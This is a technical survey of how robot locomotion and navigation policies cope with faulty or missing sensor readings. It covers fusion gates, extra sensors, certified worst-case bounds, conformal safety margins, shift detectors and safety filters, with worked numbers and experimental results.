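A walking robot touches the ground at every step, so it can use contact to check its sensors' readings of the terrain. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) trained ANYmal's walking controller to do this. Jin and colleagues later used the same controller to carry out their policy's commands.

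PPO trains a privileged teacher with exact terrain data, and a student learns to imitate it from noisy terrain heights and proprioception. The student combines the two senses in three steps:

1. A recurrent network reads the proprioception p, the encoded terrain heights e and its previous state, and outputs a preliminary belief b′.
2. A small network computes a gate α = σ(g₁(b′)), where σ is a function that keeps every entry between 0 and 1.
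3. The final belief is b = g₂(b′) + α · e, where g₂ is another small network.

Where α is near 0, the terrain reading cannot pass directly into the belief, but it can still have some influence through b′, which also depends on e.

Tests on the robot show how the belief changes after contact. A foam block looked solid, so the robot prepared to step onto it. When its foot sank, the controller lowered its height estimate and kept the correction after lifting the foot. With a transparent block, the estimate rose once a leg touched it. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, adjusted its gait and climbed the rest.

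This robustness probably came more from training with noisy and useless terrain readings, together with the recurrent memory, than from the gate. The gate mostly helped the student use good readings. On terrain made of boxes, it reduced the difference between the student's and teacher's actions by 17% when terrain noise was small, but by only 4% when the noise was large.

By default, the controller also treats ground hidden beyond an edge as a continuation of the surface, and Miki and colleagues warn that the robot may step off and fall.

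### Walking with a covered camera since 2025

Later walking robots differ in how they combine vision and proprioception. *RENet* (2025) switches between two estimators when the depth images become noisy. *KiVi* (2025) keeps the two senses in separate parts of the network, and its four-legged robot kept walking with its camera covered. A version without this separation sometimes pitched abruptly.

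*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate that either passes or blocks all the information from the depth camera. The gate closes when its score falls below 0.5 and reopens only at 0.8, which prevents rapid switching. The teacher practises with and without terrain data, so the student can also learn to walk blind.

In simulated tests with strong image corruption, the full system succeeded in about 99% of runs, averaged over five types of ordinary terrain. A version without the gate or the uncertainty estimate that feeds it reached about 85%, and a version whose teacher had never walked without vision reached 0%. Detecting bad images is therefore of little use unless the policy has also learned to walk without vision.

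The real robot then walked on flat ground and stairs with six kinds of corruption, including a covered lens, a flashlight and a mirror. It made five attempts in each condition. It failed only under strong motion blur on stairs, where it succeeded in three of five attempts at 0.5 m/s and two at 1 m/s.

*CAP* (2026) instead keeps both senses active in a humanoid robot. A recurrent network learns to reconstruct clean depth from damaged images, while a separate encoder reads proprioception. In simulation with heavily damaged images, CAP succeeded in 97.6% of runs, compared with 86.3% for a switching policy with the same capacity and training noise. The best switching threshold was so high that this policy used its blind branch less than 1% of the time, evidently because partly damaged images still contained useful information.

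The real humanoid succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with the camera partly covered. With the camera fully covered, it climbed stairs in all five attempts but failed all 15 attempts at platforms, gaps and mixed terrain. Proprioception can guide a foot up a regular staircase, but it cannot detect a gap, wall or tree ahead, so the good results on stairs are weak evidence of how well the robot would avoid collisions.

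*CAP* also documents a false memory. When the humanoid climbed stairs with its camera covered and reached flat ground, it took one extra high step, as if the stairs continued. A version trained without errors deliberately added to the recurrent network's output took two extra high steps. The paper shows only one example of each, so it does not measure how often this happens.

### When a second distance sensor helps, and when it hurts

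Adding a sensor makes a robot safer only if the policy can manage when either one fails. Suppose each of two sensors fails 5% of the time, independently. If either sensor is enough, the robot is without the necessary information 0.25% of the time. If the policy needs both, this rises to 9.75%, almost twice the 5% for a single sensor. Darkness or fog may also affect both sensors at once, which reduces the benefit of having two.

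Sawant and colleagues' drone, which combined depth and grayscale images, showed a related drawback, crashing more often than the baseline when its depth images were clean. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* gives more detailed results from a simulated robot with two cameras and a lidar. The robot's network copies the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, known as a connectome. The lidar measures 32 distances of up to 8 m across 270° and feeds them to 37 neurons that, in a fly, respond to vibration of the head bristles.

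The networks learned by imitating a classical planner, not by reinforcement learning. Each had 12 seconds to cross a 14 × 14 m arena with 20 obstacles. The table gives success rates over 500 runs for the connectome network, a version trained without lidar, and a "small-world" control network of similar size with artificial wiring.

| Camera condition | Connectome, lidar on | Connectome, lidar switched off | Connectome trained without lidar | Small-world, lidar on | Small-world, lidar switched off |
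|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both working | 96.6% | 83.8% | 95.2% | 88.8% | 71.4% |
| Left off | 73.4% | 55.0% | 83.4% | 71.0% | 37.4% |
| Right off | 91.6% | 74.4% | 81.0% | 62.4% | 59.8% |
| Both off | 64.6% | 45.2% | 53.4% | 53.0% | 36.2% |
| Unfamiliar textures | 58.4% | 44.2% | 29.2% | 7.4% | 26.8% |

With both cameras off, lidar raised the connectome network's success rate from 45.2% to 64.6%. The lower figure comes from a network that always had lidar in training and then lost it. A version trained without lidar reached 53.4%, so adding lidar improved success by closer to 11 percentage points than 19. That version also averaged 13.9 collisions per run, compared with 40.1 for the network using lidar. The lower count may not reflect better navigation, because collisions did not end a run and a stalled robot can avoid them.

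With only the left camera off, the version trained without lidar did ten points better. Each network was trained only once, so this difference could be due to chance in training rather than the lidar.

The connectome network handled short interruptions much better than a complete loss of vision. When both cameras switched off for two seconds in every four, it succeeded in 89.6% of runs. But the lidar stayed on, so the test does not separate the effect of memory from the effect of the lidar.

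Adding lidar did the clearest harm in the test with unfamiliar textures, which changed the camera images but left the lidar readings correct. It raised the connectome network's success from 44.2% to 58.4% but cut the small-world network's from 26.8% to 7.4%. The small-world network's collisions also fell, from 44.9 to 4.7 per run, possibly because the robot moved less. Its success may have dropped because it had learned to use particular combinations of scan and image, but the experiment did not test this.

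Two other reinforcement learning studies show that robustness to sensor failure depends on how a network combines its inputs. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), simulated agents lost their audio input for half of all time steps. A recurrent model could carry its estimate forward, while a version that simply joined the inputs into one list fell to 30.9% success. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (2026) corrupted one input at a time in a robot-arm task. Corrupting the 3D point cloud hardly affected most methods, because they relied mainly on colour and depth images. A sensor that a network uses so little is also unlikely to help when the others fail.

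In supervised perception, *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) found that combining a damaged sensor with a working one can give worse results than using the working sensor alone. A network that estimated the reliability of its camera features and gave unreliable ones less weight lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy under sensor failures, compared with about five points for a standard method. The test measured how well the network labelled a 3D scene, so it does not show whether a robot using those labels would avoid more collisions.

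## Can the harm from wrong readings be bounded?

Memory and extra sensors helped with the faults that researchers tried, but no set of tests can include every fault. A mathematical bound would cover every wrong reading up to a certain size, including ones nobody has thought of. Several such bounds exist, but they work best for small errors and much less well for large missing patches, which did the most damage in tests.

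### From a wrong image to a wrong action

A network's Lipschitz constant L limits how fast its output can change. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a fault changes the image by Δx, the latent vector changes by at most L_encoder · ‖Δx‖. The policy can stretch that change by at most L_policy, so the change in the action is

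‖Δa‖ ≤ L_policy · L_encoder · ‖Δx‖.

This assumes that the policy's memory and other inputs stay the same, and that the policy uses the encoder's mean μ instead of a random draw.

In a 224 × 224 pixel image with depths scaled to 0–1, an error of 0.01 at every pixel has length 0.01 × √50,176 ≈ 2.2. If half the pixels are wrong by 0.8, the length is 0.8 × √25,088 ≈ 127. The pole from the earlier example fills 1.3% of the image and differs from the background by 0.5, so adding it to the image produces a change of length about 13.

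The table gives the largest possible change in the action for two values of L, the product of the two constants. The action consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, as it does for Kulkarni and Alexis's drone, so it cannot change by more than 2√3 ≈ 3.5.

| Change in the image | Length | Limit with L = 0.05 | Limit with L = 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel wrong by 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
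| A pole appears | 13 | 0.64 | 0.012 |
| Half the pixels wrong by 0.8 | 127 | 6.3 | 0.11 |

With L = 0.05, the limit is useful for the small errors, but for the half-wrong image it is larger than any change the drone could make, so it gives no information. A less sensitive network with L = 0.0009 lowers the limit for the half-wrong image to 0.11, but the policy could then barely react to the pole.

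Engineers also rarely know L exactly. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bounds it by multiplying the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most that its weights can stretch a vector. Four layers with a norm of 3 each give a bound of 81, but the true constant may be far lower because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. A bound calculated around one input is often much tighter, but it holds only for small errors. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) keeps L low during training and uses it to bound how much performance an imitation policy can lose.

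### How errors build up over a run

Each action changes the robot's position and therefore its next reading. Let d be the distance between the robot and where it would have been with correct readings. Suppose wrong readings add at most c to this distance at each step, and the robot's normal behaviour multiplies the existing distance by at most ρ. Then

dₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ · dₜ + c.

With c = 1 cm and ten steps per second, the limit after ten seconds depends heavily on ρ:

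- If ρ = 0.9, the robot steers back towards its original path, and d never exceeds 10 cm.
- If ρ = 1, the errors simply add up to 1 m.
- If ρ = 1.05, the limit is 26 m, which is useless in a room.

Obstacles tend to push ρ above 1. A robot heading straight for a pole may pass it on the left or the right depending on whether it starts a centimetre further left or right. Two almost identical runs then end up far apart. Both may be safe, so a limit on how far the robot strays is different from a limit on crashes.

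### Training for the worst reading

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied the worst case directly. The robot is in state s, but the policy receives some other state ŝ from a set B(s) of allowed errors, chosen to make the total reward as low as possible. The robot still moves from its true state. They prove that the expected total reward falls by at most

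α · max D( π(s), π(ŝ) ), with α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R.

R is the largest absolute reward possible in one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. D is the total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for the two readings, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

The constant α accounts for errors that build up over a run, and is about 19,800 when γ = 0.99 and R = 1. Total reward can then only range from −100 to 100, so no error can lower it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if a wrong reading changes the action probabilities by less than about 1%.

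The bound is more useful as a guide for training. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to PPO for the largest change in the average action that any reading in B(s) can cause. They tested this on simulated robots that learn to hop or walk from measurements of their own state. The table gives average rewards over 50 runs. "Worst" is the reward under the most harmful of several kinds of deliberately chosen error, so the true worst case may be lower.

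| Robot | PPO, correct | PPO, random errors | PPO, worst errors | With penalty, correct | With penalty, random errors | With penalty, worst errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 3,080 | 1,403 |
| Walker | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 4,895 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,074 |

Random errors made little difference to ordinary PPO, but adversarially chosen errors within the same size limit cut its reward by 77% to 83%. Adversarial errors do more harm because they can all push the action the same way, whereas random errors partly cancel. If an action depends equally on n inputs, the worst combination of errors has about √n times the effect of a typical random one, or about 224 times for the 224 × 224 image.

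A test with random noise can therefore make a policy look much safer than it is in the worst case. A worst-case bound is far too pessimistic for ordinary sensor noise, which will almost never form the worst combination of errors. A missing patch is an intermediate case because nobody chose its position, but its errors can all point the same way across a whole obstacle.

Training on harmful errors without the penalty worked badly. When half the training steps contained them, the hopper's reward fell to 174 even with correct readings. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, among policies that use only the current reading, there may be none that is best from every starting state. A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), alternates between training the policy and training the source of the errors.

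### Choosing the action with the best worst case

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) changes how the robot uses a trained network without changing the network itself. The network estimates the future reward Q of each available action. Normally, the robot takes the action with the highest Q for the state it observes. The modified method assumes that the true state lies in a box around the observed one. It finds the lowest Q each action could have within that box, then takes the action for which this value is highest.

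For example, going straight might have a Q of 0.9 if a pedestrian is exactly where the sensor reports, but only 0.1 if the pedestrian is 10 cm further left. If turning right has a Q of at least 0.6 for every position in the box, the robot turns right.

Finding the exact lowest Q takes too long on a moving robot, so the software calculates a guaranteed lower bound. It passes the box through the network one layer at a time. Each unit outputs max(0, x), which bends at x = 0. Where x could be positive or negative, the software replaces this function with two straight lines, one above and one below. The lower bound for the whole network is then linear, so its minimum over the box has an exact formula.

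The method also produces a certificate. The chosen action's Q can fall short of the best action's by at most

(highest upper limit of any action) − (lower limit of the chosen action).

If no action in the example could have a Q above 0.95, the certificate is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. This limits the loss calculated from the network's Q estimates, so it limits the real loss only if those estimates are correct.

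The collision test used a simulated robot that moved at 1 m/s and could choose from 11 turns between −30° and 30°. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and lost 0.25 for a collision. Another agent moved in a straight line without giving way. The only errors were in the robot's reading of that agent's position, which was off by up to 23 cm along each axis with deliberately chosen errors and up to 50 cm with random ones. Each setting had 500 runs.

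For both kinds of error, collisions became less frequent as the box grew. Average reward rose until the box extended about 10 cm in each direction, but dropped sharply beyond about 20 cm. When it extended 2 m, the robot ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even with correct readings.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019), an earlier version of the work, attributes the retreat to the network's poor estimates in situations unlike those it was trained on. It adds that even a perfect network could make the robot stop or retreat if every action might end in a collision. The rewards encourage this, since running away gives a reward of 0 and a collision gives −0.25.

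Large missing patches would probably cause the same behaviour. A missing pixel could have any depth from 0 to 1, so the worst case always includes an obstacle behind the patch. With half the view missing, almost every way forward might be blocked.

The calculation is fast, averaging 1.85 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.30 for the ordinary network, but that network had only two layers of 64 units and a short list of inputs. Everett and colleagues also applied the idea to images from the video game Pong. The only error in that test was a ball shifted by a few pixels, so the software could run the network once for every possible position. This would work for any fault with a short list of possible true images, but a large patch could hide far too many possible scenes to check.

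### Certificates for a whole run

*CAMP in the Odyssey* takes a different approach, which puts a lower limit on the expected reward of a whole run instead of checking one decision at a time. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses policy smoothing, which adds random noise to every reading before the policy receives it. If a fault is small compared with this noise, the noisy readings are distributed almost the same way with and without it, so the results cannot differ much. For normal noise with standard deviation σ, a success rate of p without the fault guarantees a rate with it of at least

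F( F⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution and B is the length of all the errors in the run taken together.

This is practical for short inputs but not for images. Suppose p = 95% and every number in the input is wrong by 0.01 for 100 steps. To guarantee a success rate of 50%, a policy with ten input numbers needs σ ≈ 0.19, while a policy with a 224 × 224 image needs σ ≈ 14. Noise that strong is 14 times the full range of depths and would hide the scene.

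*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends such certificates to measures that give bad runs extra weight. Risk-averse training generally produced higher guaranteed results than ordinary training, especially for large errors, but more risk aversion was not always better. These certificates still require a maximum error size.

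### Keeping a learned sensor near its training data

Perception errors often grow when a robot reaches places unlike those in its training data. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) use this relationship to limit how errors feed back over a run. Their system estimates a vehicle's position from camera images and passes the estimate to a conventional controller.

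Let R be the largest error on the training data, and S the rate at which the error e grows with distance from that data. With perfect estimates, the vehicle would stay within a distance D of the training data. The controller turns an error e into an extra deviation of at most Φ · e. Together, these give

distance ≤ D + Φ · e and e ≤ R + S · distance.

An error can thus take the vehicle further from the training data, which makes the next error larger. Substituting the limit on distance into the limit on e gives

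e ≤ (R + S · D) / (1 − S · Φ),

which holds only if S · Φ is less than 1.

With R = 5 cm, D = 10 cm and S = 0.5, a controller with Φ = 1 keeps the error below 20 cm. With Φ = 1.8 the limit is 1 m, and with Φ = 2 there is no limit. A gentler controller can therefore make the guarantee possible, but may follow its path less closely. The vehicle must also stay within the region where S is valid. Dean and colleagues prove that, for some systems, if the condition on Φ is broken, some pattern of errors can make the vehicle unstable.

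The experiments used images of a moving white circle and dashboard images from the CARLA driving simulator. Controllers that met the condition kept the system near the training data, while standard ones let it drift away until the position estimates failed. The task was path following and did not include obstacle avoidance, and the method requires known linear dynamics.

The guarantee also depends on the camera. Dirt on the lens changes the image without moving the vehicle, so values of R and S measured with a clean lens may no longer be valid.

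### Conformal prediction: a margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a network's errors on a calibration set to choose a safety margin that would have been large enough for most of them. It does not require knowing how sensitive the network is. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a four-legged robot. A pretrained detector draws boxes around obstacles in the depth camera's data, and a conventional planner avoids the boxes, so the system does not use reinforcement learning.

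They calibrated it in four steps:

1. Simulate 400 rooms, each 8 × 8 m with one to five chairs, and run the detector from the same 2,000 robot positions in each.
2. For each room, find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible chair from every position.
3. Sort the 400 margins and choose one large enough for at least 85% of new rooms.
4. In use, extend every side of every box by this margin and let the planner use only the remaining free space.

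The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If a new room comes from the same source as the 400 calibration rooms, the margin it needs is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 401. It therefore has at least a 341/401 chance, or 85%, of being no larger than the 341st smallest calibration margin. This probability is an average over possible calibration sets. Dixit and colleagues choose a slightly higher rank so that the 85% holds for their particular set with 99% confidence.

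The real robot used a margin of 73 cm, which shrinks a 1.8 m wide passage to about 40 cm. The robot recovers some space by treating an area as free once any view has shown it to be free. This is safe because the margin has to work from every position in a room at once.

That requirement matters because a larger margin changes the robot's route and so what its camera sees. A comparison method that averaged errors over positions chose a margin of 2 cm. In 30 real room layouts, the robot avoided collisions in 27 with the larger margin but hit a chair in half the layouts with the 2 cm margin. The larger margin's 90% success rate met the 85% target, but a robot that is safe only 80% of the time would avoid collisions in at least 27 of 30 layouts about one time in eight. A similar margin led to no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms.

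The guarantee is also an average over rooms. If the lens is dirty in one room in 100, the robot could crash in every such room and still meet the target. Dixit and colleagues explain that calibration can include sensor errors by treating them as part of the room, but the errors must then be as common in calibration as in use.

The method works for any detector whose predicted obstacles can be enlarged by adjusting a single number. It does not transfer directly to a policy that takes a latent vector as input, because a latent vector has no boxes to enlarge.

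### When the sensor differs from calibration

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that the order of the calibration and test cases does not affect their joint probability. A sensor shift breaks this assumption. Suppose a fault adds 30 cm to the margin that every room needs. The 73 cm margin is then enough only for rooms that previously needed 43 cm or less. If those made up 40% of the calibration rooms, the real coverage is about 40%, while the calculation still gives 85%.

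Robust conformal prediction adds an allowance for the shift. If the shift can raise the required margin by at most r in every room, adding r to the margin restores the guarantee. In the example, the margin becomes 1.03 m, so the robot can no longer use the 1.8 m passage. If the fault hides a whole chair, r may have to be as large as the room.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep this allowance small. They describe the current conditions using something the robot can measure, such as traffic density or visibility. A generative model then produces typical prediction errors for those conditions, and r only has to cover the difference between the generated and real errors. They estimate that difference from test data. For unfamiliar conditions, they use data from the most similar known ones.

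Their simulated vehicle had to pass two moving obstacles in ten shifted environments, five of which were absent from the generative model's training. When the vehicle planned its whole route at the start, calibrating on the original environment led to frequent safety violations, and calibrating on generated errors without an allowance led to some. With the allowance, the method met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. Replanning during the run reduced collisions even for methods that missed the coverage target.

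This experiment changed how the obstacles moved but not the sensor. To handle a dirty lens the same way, engineers would need to measure how dirty it is and have examples of the resulting errors.

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) use new, unlabeled data to estimate how much coverage is lost and to reduce that loss. Their method uses optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another. A robot would still have to collect readings from its faulty sensor before it could make the correction.

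The correction can cause another shift. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins change how robots behave, which changes their future errors and may void the guarantee. Its method compares the errors under the old and new margins, using the same randomness, and allows for the difference. A robot that enlarges its margins after a sensor fault would need to allow for the effect of the larger margins as well as the fault.

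## Can a robot notice the shift and protect itself?

The guarantees for safety margins hold only if errors stay below an assumed limit or resemble those in the calibration data. A robot can also check its readings during use and switch to safer behaviour when they stop looking normal. This requires a detector that reacts to dangerous changes but not harmless ones, and something safe for the robot to do when the detector is triggered.

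### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns to rebuild the kinds of images in its training set, so it often rebuilds other kinds badly. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used this to decide when a robot should trust its navigation network. The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoencoder on the kinds of images that the navigation network learned from.
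2. Measure its reconstruction errors on familiar images and set a threshold above most of them.
3. In use, rebuild each new image and calculate the error.
4. If the error exceeds the threshold, ignore the navigation network and use a simpler behaviour that is known to be safe.

In familiar types of places, the robot moved 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. In unfamiliar ones, it reverted to the safe behaviour and collected new training data. The navigation network was trained with supervised learning, not reinforcement learning.

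One way to set the threshold is to fit a probability distribution to the errors on normal inputs and choose the value that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes a simpler rule that uses a multiple of the errors' standard deviation.

A pipeline with a frozen VAE could use the same test by keeping the decoder on the robot. But if the reconstruction error skips invalid pixels, as some training losses do, missing pixels add nothing to it, however many there are. Counting valid readings would catch many such faults. In the earlier wheelchair test, a film on the lidar's window cut the count by 23%, but mist cut it by only 4%, which is harder to tell from ordinary variation.

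An autoencoder can also rebuild an unfamiliar scene well. For example, a linear one can rebuild any combination of the patterns it has learned, so if it has learned a wall on the left and a wall on the right, it may rebuild a narrow corridor that never appeared in training. A scan through a glass door can escape detection in the same way.

Averaging the error over the image is a problem here too. In the earlier pole example, erasing the pole gave a slightly smaller average error than making every surface look 60 cm too close, so a threshold low enough to catch the missing pole would also raise an alarm for the less dangerous mistake.

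### Distance in latent space

A detector can work on the latent vector instead of the image. It measures how far the vector is from those of the training images:

d² = Σ ( (μ − m) / s )².

Here μ is one of the latent numbers for the new image, and m and s are that number's mean and standard deviation over the training set. This takes little computation because the robot has already calculated the latent vector and does not need the decoder.

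The detector can miss a large change in one entry of the vector because d² sums over all the entries. Suppose the vector has 64 independent, normally distributed entries. Familiar images then have an average d² of 64, and a threshold of 93 gives false alarms on 1% of them. A fault that moves one entry by five standard deviations raises the average to only 89, so the detector misses it in about 60% of frames.

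The latent distance also cannot reflect anything the encoder discards. If the encoder drops thin poles, an image with an unusual pole gets the same latent vector as one without it. Reconstruction error can still reveal the pole, because it is measured against the original image.

*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) presents a network that uses its latent variables both to control a car and to identify situations for which it has too little training data.

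### Disagreement among several networks

Networks trained on different samples of the same data usually agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, used this to make a robot slow down when it was unsure. Each network reads a small grayscale image and a planned sequence of commands, and outputs a score f for the danger of a collision. The software then calculates a cautious collision probability,

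P = 1 / (1 + e^−y), with y = mean(f) + λ · std(f),

and multiplies it by the square of the robot's speed to get a collision cost. With λ = 2 and a mean score of −3, P is 7% if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, but 73% if it is 2. The planner then tends to choose a slower command.

To get varied networks, Kahn and colleagues trained each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the full dataset. They also switched off random units each time a network ran, a technique called dropout. They used 50 networks in simulation but only five on the real robots, which had to decide in real time.

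In simulation, this made a drone collide at lower speeds while it was learning to pass a cylinder. Kahn and colleagues also tested a constant penalty in place of the disagreement. Small constants did not make the drone safer, and a large one made it safer but much slower. Using the disagreement therefore made the drone careful when it needed to be, instead of slower everywhere.

On a real model car, the method led to 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s during training. The final success rate was almost 70% with or without it. These experiments measured caution while the robot was still learning, so they did not test a trained policy under a sensor shift.

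*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) tested sensor faults on a simulated robot avoiding one moving obstacle. The robot received the obstacle's position, velocity and radius instead of a scan. Five networks, each run 20 times with different units switched off, predicted the collision risk of 11 possible directions. The robot chose a direction by weighing the average risk, the disagreement among the predictions and the time to the goal.

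None of the faults appeared in training. The table shows the disagreement summed over the 11 directions and compares the robot's collisions with those of a version that ignored disagreement.

| Fault | Disagreement | Effect on collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | About the same |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s | 0.82 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | About the same |
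| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

The disagreement rose more than fivefold when observations were dropped, but collisions did not fall, so detecting a fault does not guarantee a better response to it. The detector also missed a change in obstacle behaviour. When the robot had trained only with obstacles that moved out of its way, the disagreement hardly rose for obstacles that did not.

This miss supports Richter and Roy's warning that disagreement may be unreliable for inputs very different from the training data. A frozen encoder adds another weakness, because if a faulty image produces a familiar-looking latent vector, several policies reading that same vector will probably all agree on the wrong action.

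### Raising an alarm only when performance drops

A detector that checks only the input can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as new wallpaper. Farid, Veer and colleagues avoid this in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) by testing the robot's results instead. They train a policy with a guaranteed upper limit on its average penalty in environments like those in training. For their drone, the penalty for a run is 0 if the drone stays far enough from every obstacle, and rises towards 1 as its smallest distance from an obstacle shrinks.

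After n runs in a new setting, the detector compares the average cost C with the guaranteed limit C₀. If C is higher, it raises an alarm when

exp( −2n(C − C₀)² ) ≤ 0.05.

The left side is an upper bound on the probability of seeing such a high cost if the new setting were no harder than the training one. The detector can raise an alarm after six runs if the cost is 0.5 above its limit, but needs 38 runs if the cost is only 0.2 above it.

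One simulated test rearranged the obstacles without making the task harder for the policy. Two standard detectors that examine the network's output raised alarms on 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, which contained ten environments each. The task-driven detector raised alarms on 0.1%.

Farid and colleagues then flew a real drone ten times in each of several settings. The detector raised an alarm in the strongest wind, which a depth image cannot show. It raised no alarm when the gaps between obstacles were narrower than in training. The flights did not test sensor faults, because software generated the depth images from the obstacles' exact positions.

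This approach suits a fleet manager deciding whether drones should keep working in a building, but it is too slow to prevent the next crash because the robot must complete whole runs, some of them dangerous, before the alarm comes. A sensor fault can also corrupt the cost. If the drone uses its own depth camera to measure its closest approach, a pole missing from the images does not affect the cost, even if the drone nearly hits it.

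### False alarms and the cost of waiting

At ten frames a second, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per frame raises six false alarms a minute. A robot that stops each time will make little progress. Reducing false alarms to one an hour requires a rate of one in 36,000 frames. Even then, if a real fault occurs once in 100 hours, about 99% of alarms are false.

Averaging the detector's score over several frames reduces false alarms but delays real alarms. Suppose normal scores have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently between frames, and a fault raises the score by 3.

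| Rule | Threshold | False alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frame alone | 2.33 | 6 a minute | 0.1 s |
| Each frame alone | 4.03 | 1 an hour | 0.7 s |
| Average of the last ten frames | 1.27 | At most 1 an hour | 0.5 s |

Averaging is better than raising the threshold, but the alarm then takes half a second. A drone flying at 3.8 m/s covers 1.9 m in that time and, with the braking assumed earlier, another 1.8 m before it stops. Averaging also helps less in practice, because an odd-looking but harmless room may stay in view for many seconds.

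### Stopping is not always a safe fallback

A slow ground robot can usually stop and wait, unless it is blocking a road or a doorway. A drone can hover only if it can still estimate its motion. If that estimate comes from the failed camera, the drone may drift into a wall.

A ship needs even more room. For example, a ship moving at 5 m/s that can slow down by 0.05 m/s each second needs 250 m to stop, while the simulated ship of Larsen and colleagues detects obstacles only up to 150 m away. Even a stopped ship can drift with the wind and current.

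Lütjens and colleagues avoid a general rule to slow down because stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a highway. Their robot instead steers away from uncertain directions. They also note that switching abruptly to a separate safety controller can make a vehicle's motion unpredictable, which is a good argument for responding gradually. But steering away works only if some directions are less uncertain than others, which is not the case when the camera is completely covered.

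The fallback also needs its own training or testing. In the 2026 *PROOF* experiments on walking robots, detecting bad images helped only when the policy had also learned to walk without vision. Engineers also can't rely on a policy to stop by itself. With half its depth image missing, Sawant and colleagues' baseline often stalled but crashed in other runs.

### Checking the action instead of the input

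Before the robot carries out the policy's proposed action, a safety filter uses measured distances to check whether the action is likely to cause a collision. This check does not require the filter to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

A predictive safety filter does this by planning a short way ahead. For a ship, it could work as follows:

1. Take the policy's proposed forces on the ship.
2. Use a model of the ship's motion to look for a sequence of forces that stays clear of every measured obstacle and ends in a safe state, such as a slow circle in open water.
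3. Among all such sequences, choose the one whose first step is closest to the policy's proposal.
4. Apply that first step, then repeat with new measurements.

If the proposal can be part of a safe sequence, the filter leaves it unchanged. If the search fails at the next step, the ship can follow the rest of its previous plan, which already ends safely. The guarantee holds only if the model and the measured distances are correct and the obstacles move as predicted.

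*Omni-IGN* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned collision predictor instead of a motion model. The drone carries four colour cameras, and its PPO policy searches for the place shown in a photograph. Training did not penalise collisions, so the drone depends on the filter to avoid them.

The software estimates depth from overlapping camera images, divides the central 90° into 16 sectors, and keeps the nearest valid distance in each. A network uses these distances and the proposed action to predict the probability of a collision. If the probability exceeds 65%, the filter lowers the forward speed and turns the drone towards the more open side. After five unsuccessful corrections, the filter sets the forward speed to zero and lets the drone turn on the spot.

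In 90 simulated flights among poles, the drone reached the goal without a collision 86 times. The filter changed an average of 23.3% of the actions. In all four failures the drone hit a pole at its side, outside the filter's field of view.

These flights used simple commands to head for the goal instead of the learned policy, so they did not test how well the filter and the policy work together. There was also no comparison flight without the filter, so it is unclear how many collisions the filter prevented. The top speed was only 0.25 m/s, which makes stopping an easy fallback. The real drone's depth estimate updates about three times a second, so the drone moves 8 cm between updates at this speed but would move 1.3 m at 3.8 m/s.

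### When the filter reads the same faulty sensor

The main objection to a safety filter is that it often uses the same sensor as the policy. If a glass door is missing from the lidar scan, the policy steers towards it and the filter does not block the action. Yan and colleagues' filter has this weakness because it gets its distances from the same cameras as the policy. Fog can cause the opposite failure, in which the filter stops the robot for obstacles that do not exist.

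A filter that shares the policy's sensor is still useful when the readings are correct but the policy misinterprets them. In the earlier example of a new lidar with 180 readings, the policy assigned nearly every reading to the wrong direction. A filter that uses each beam's true angle could block a turn into the wall.

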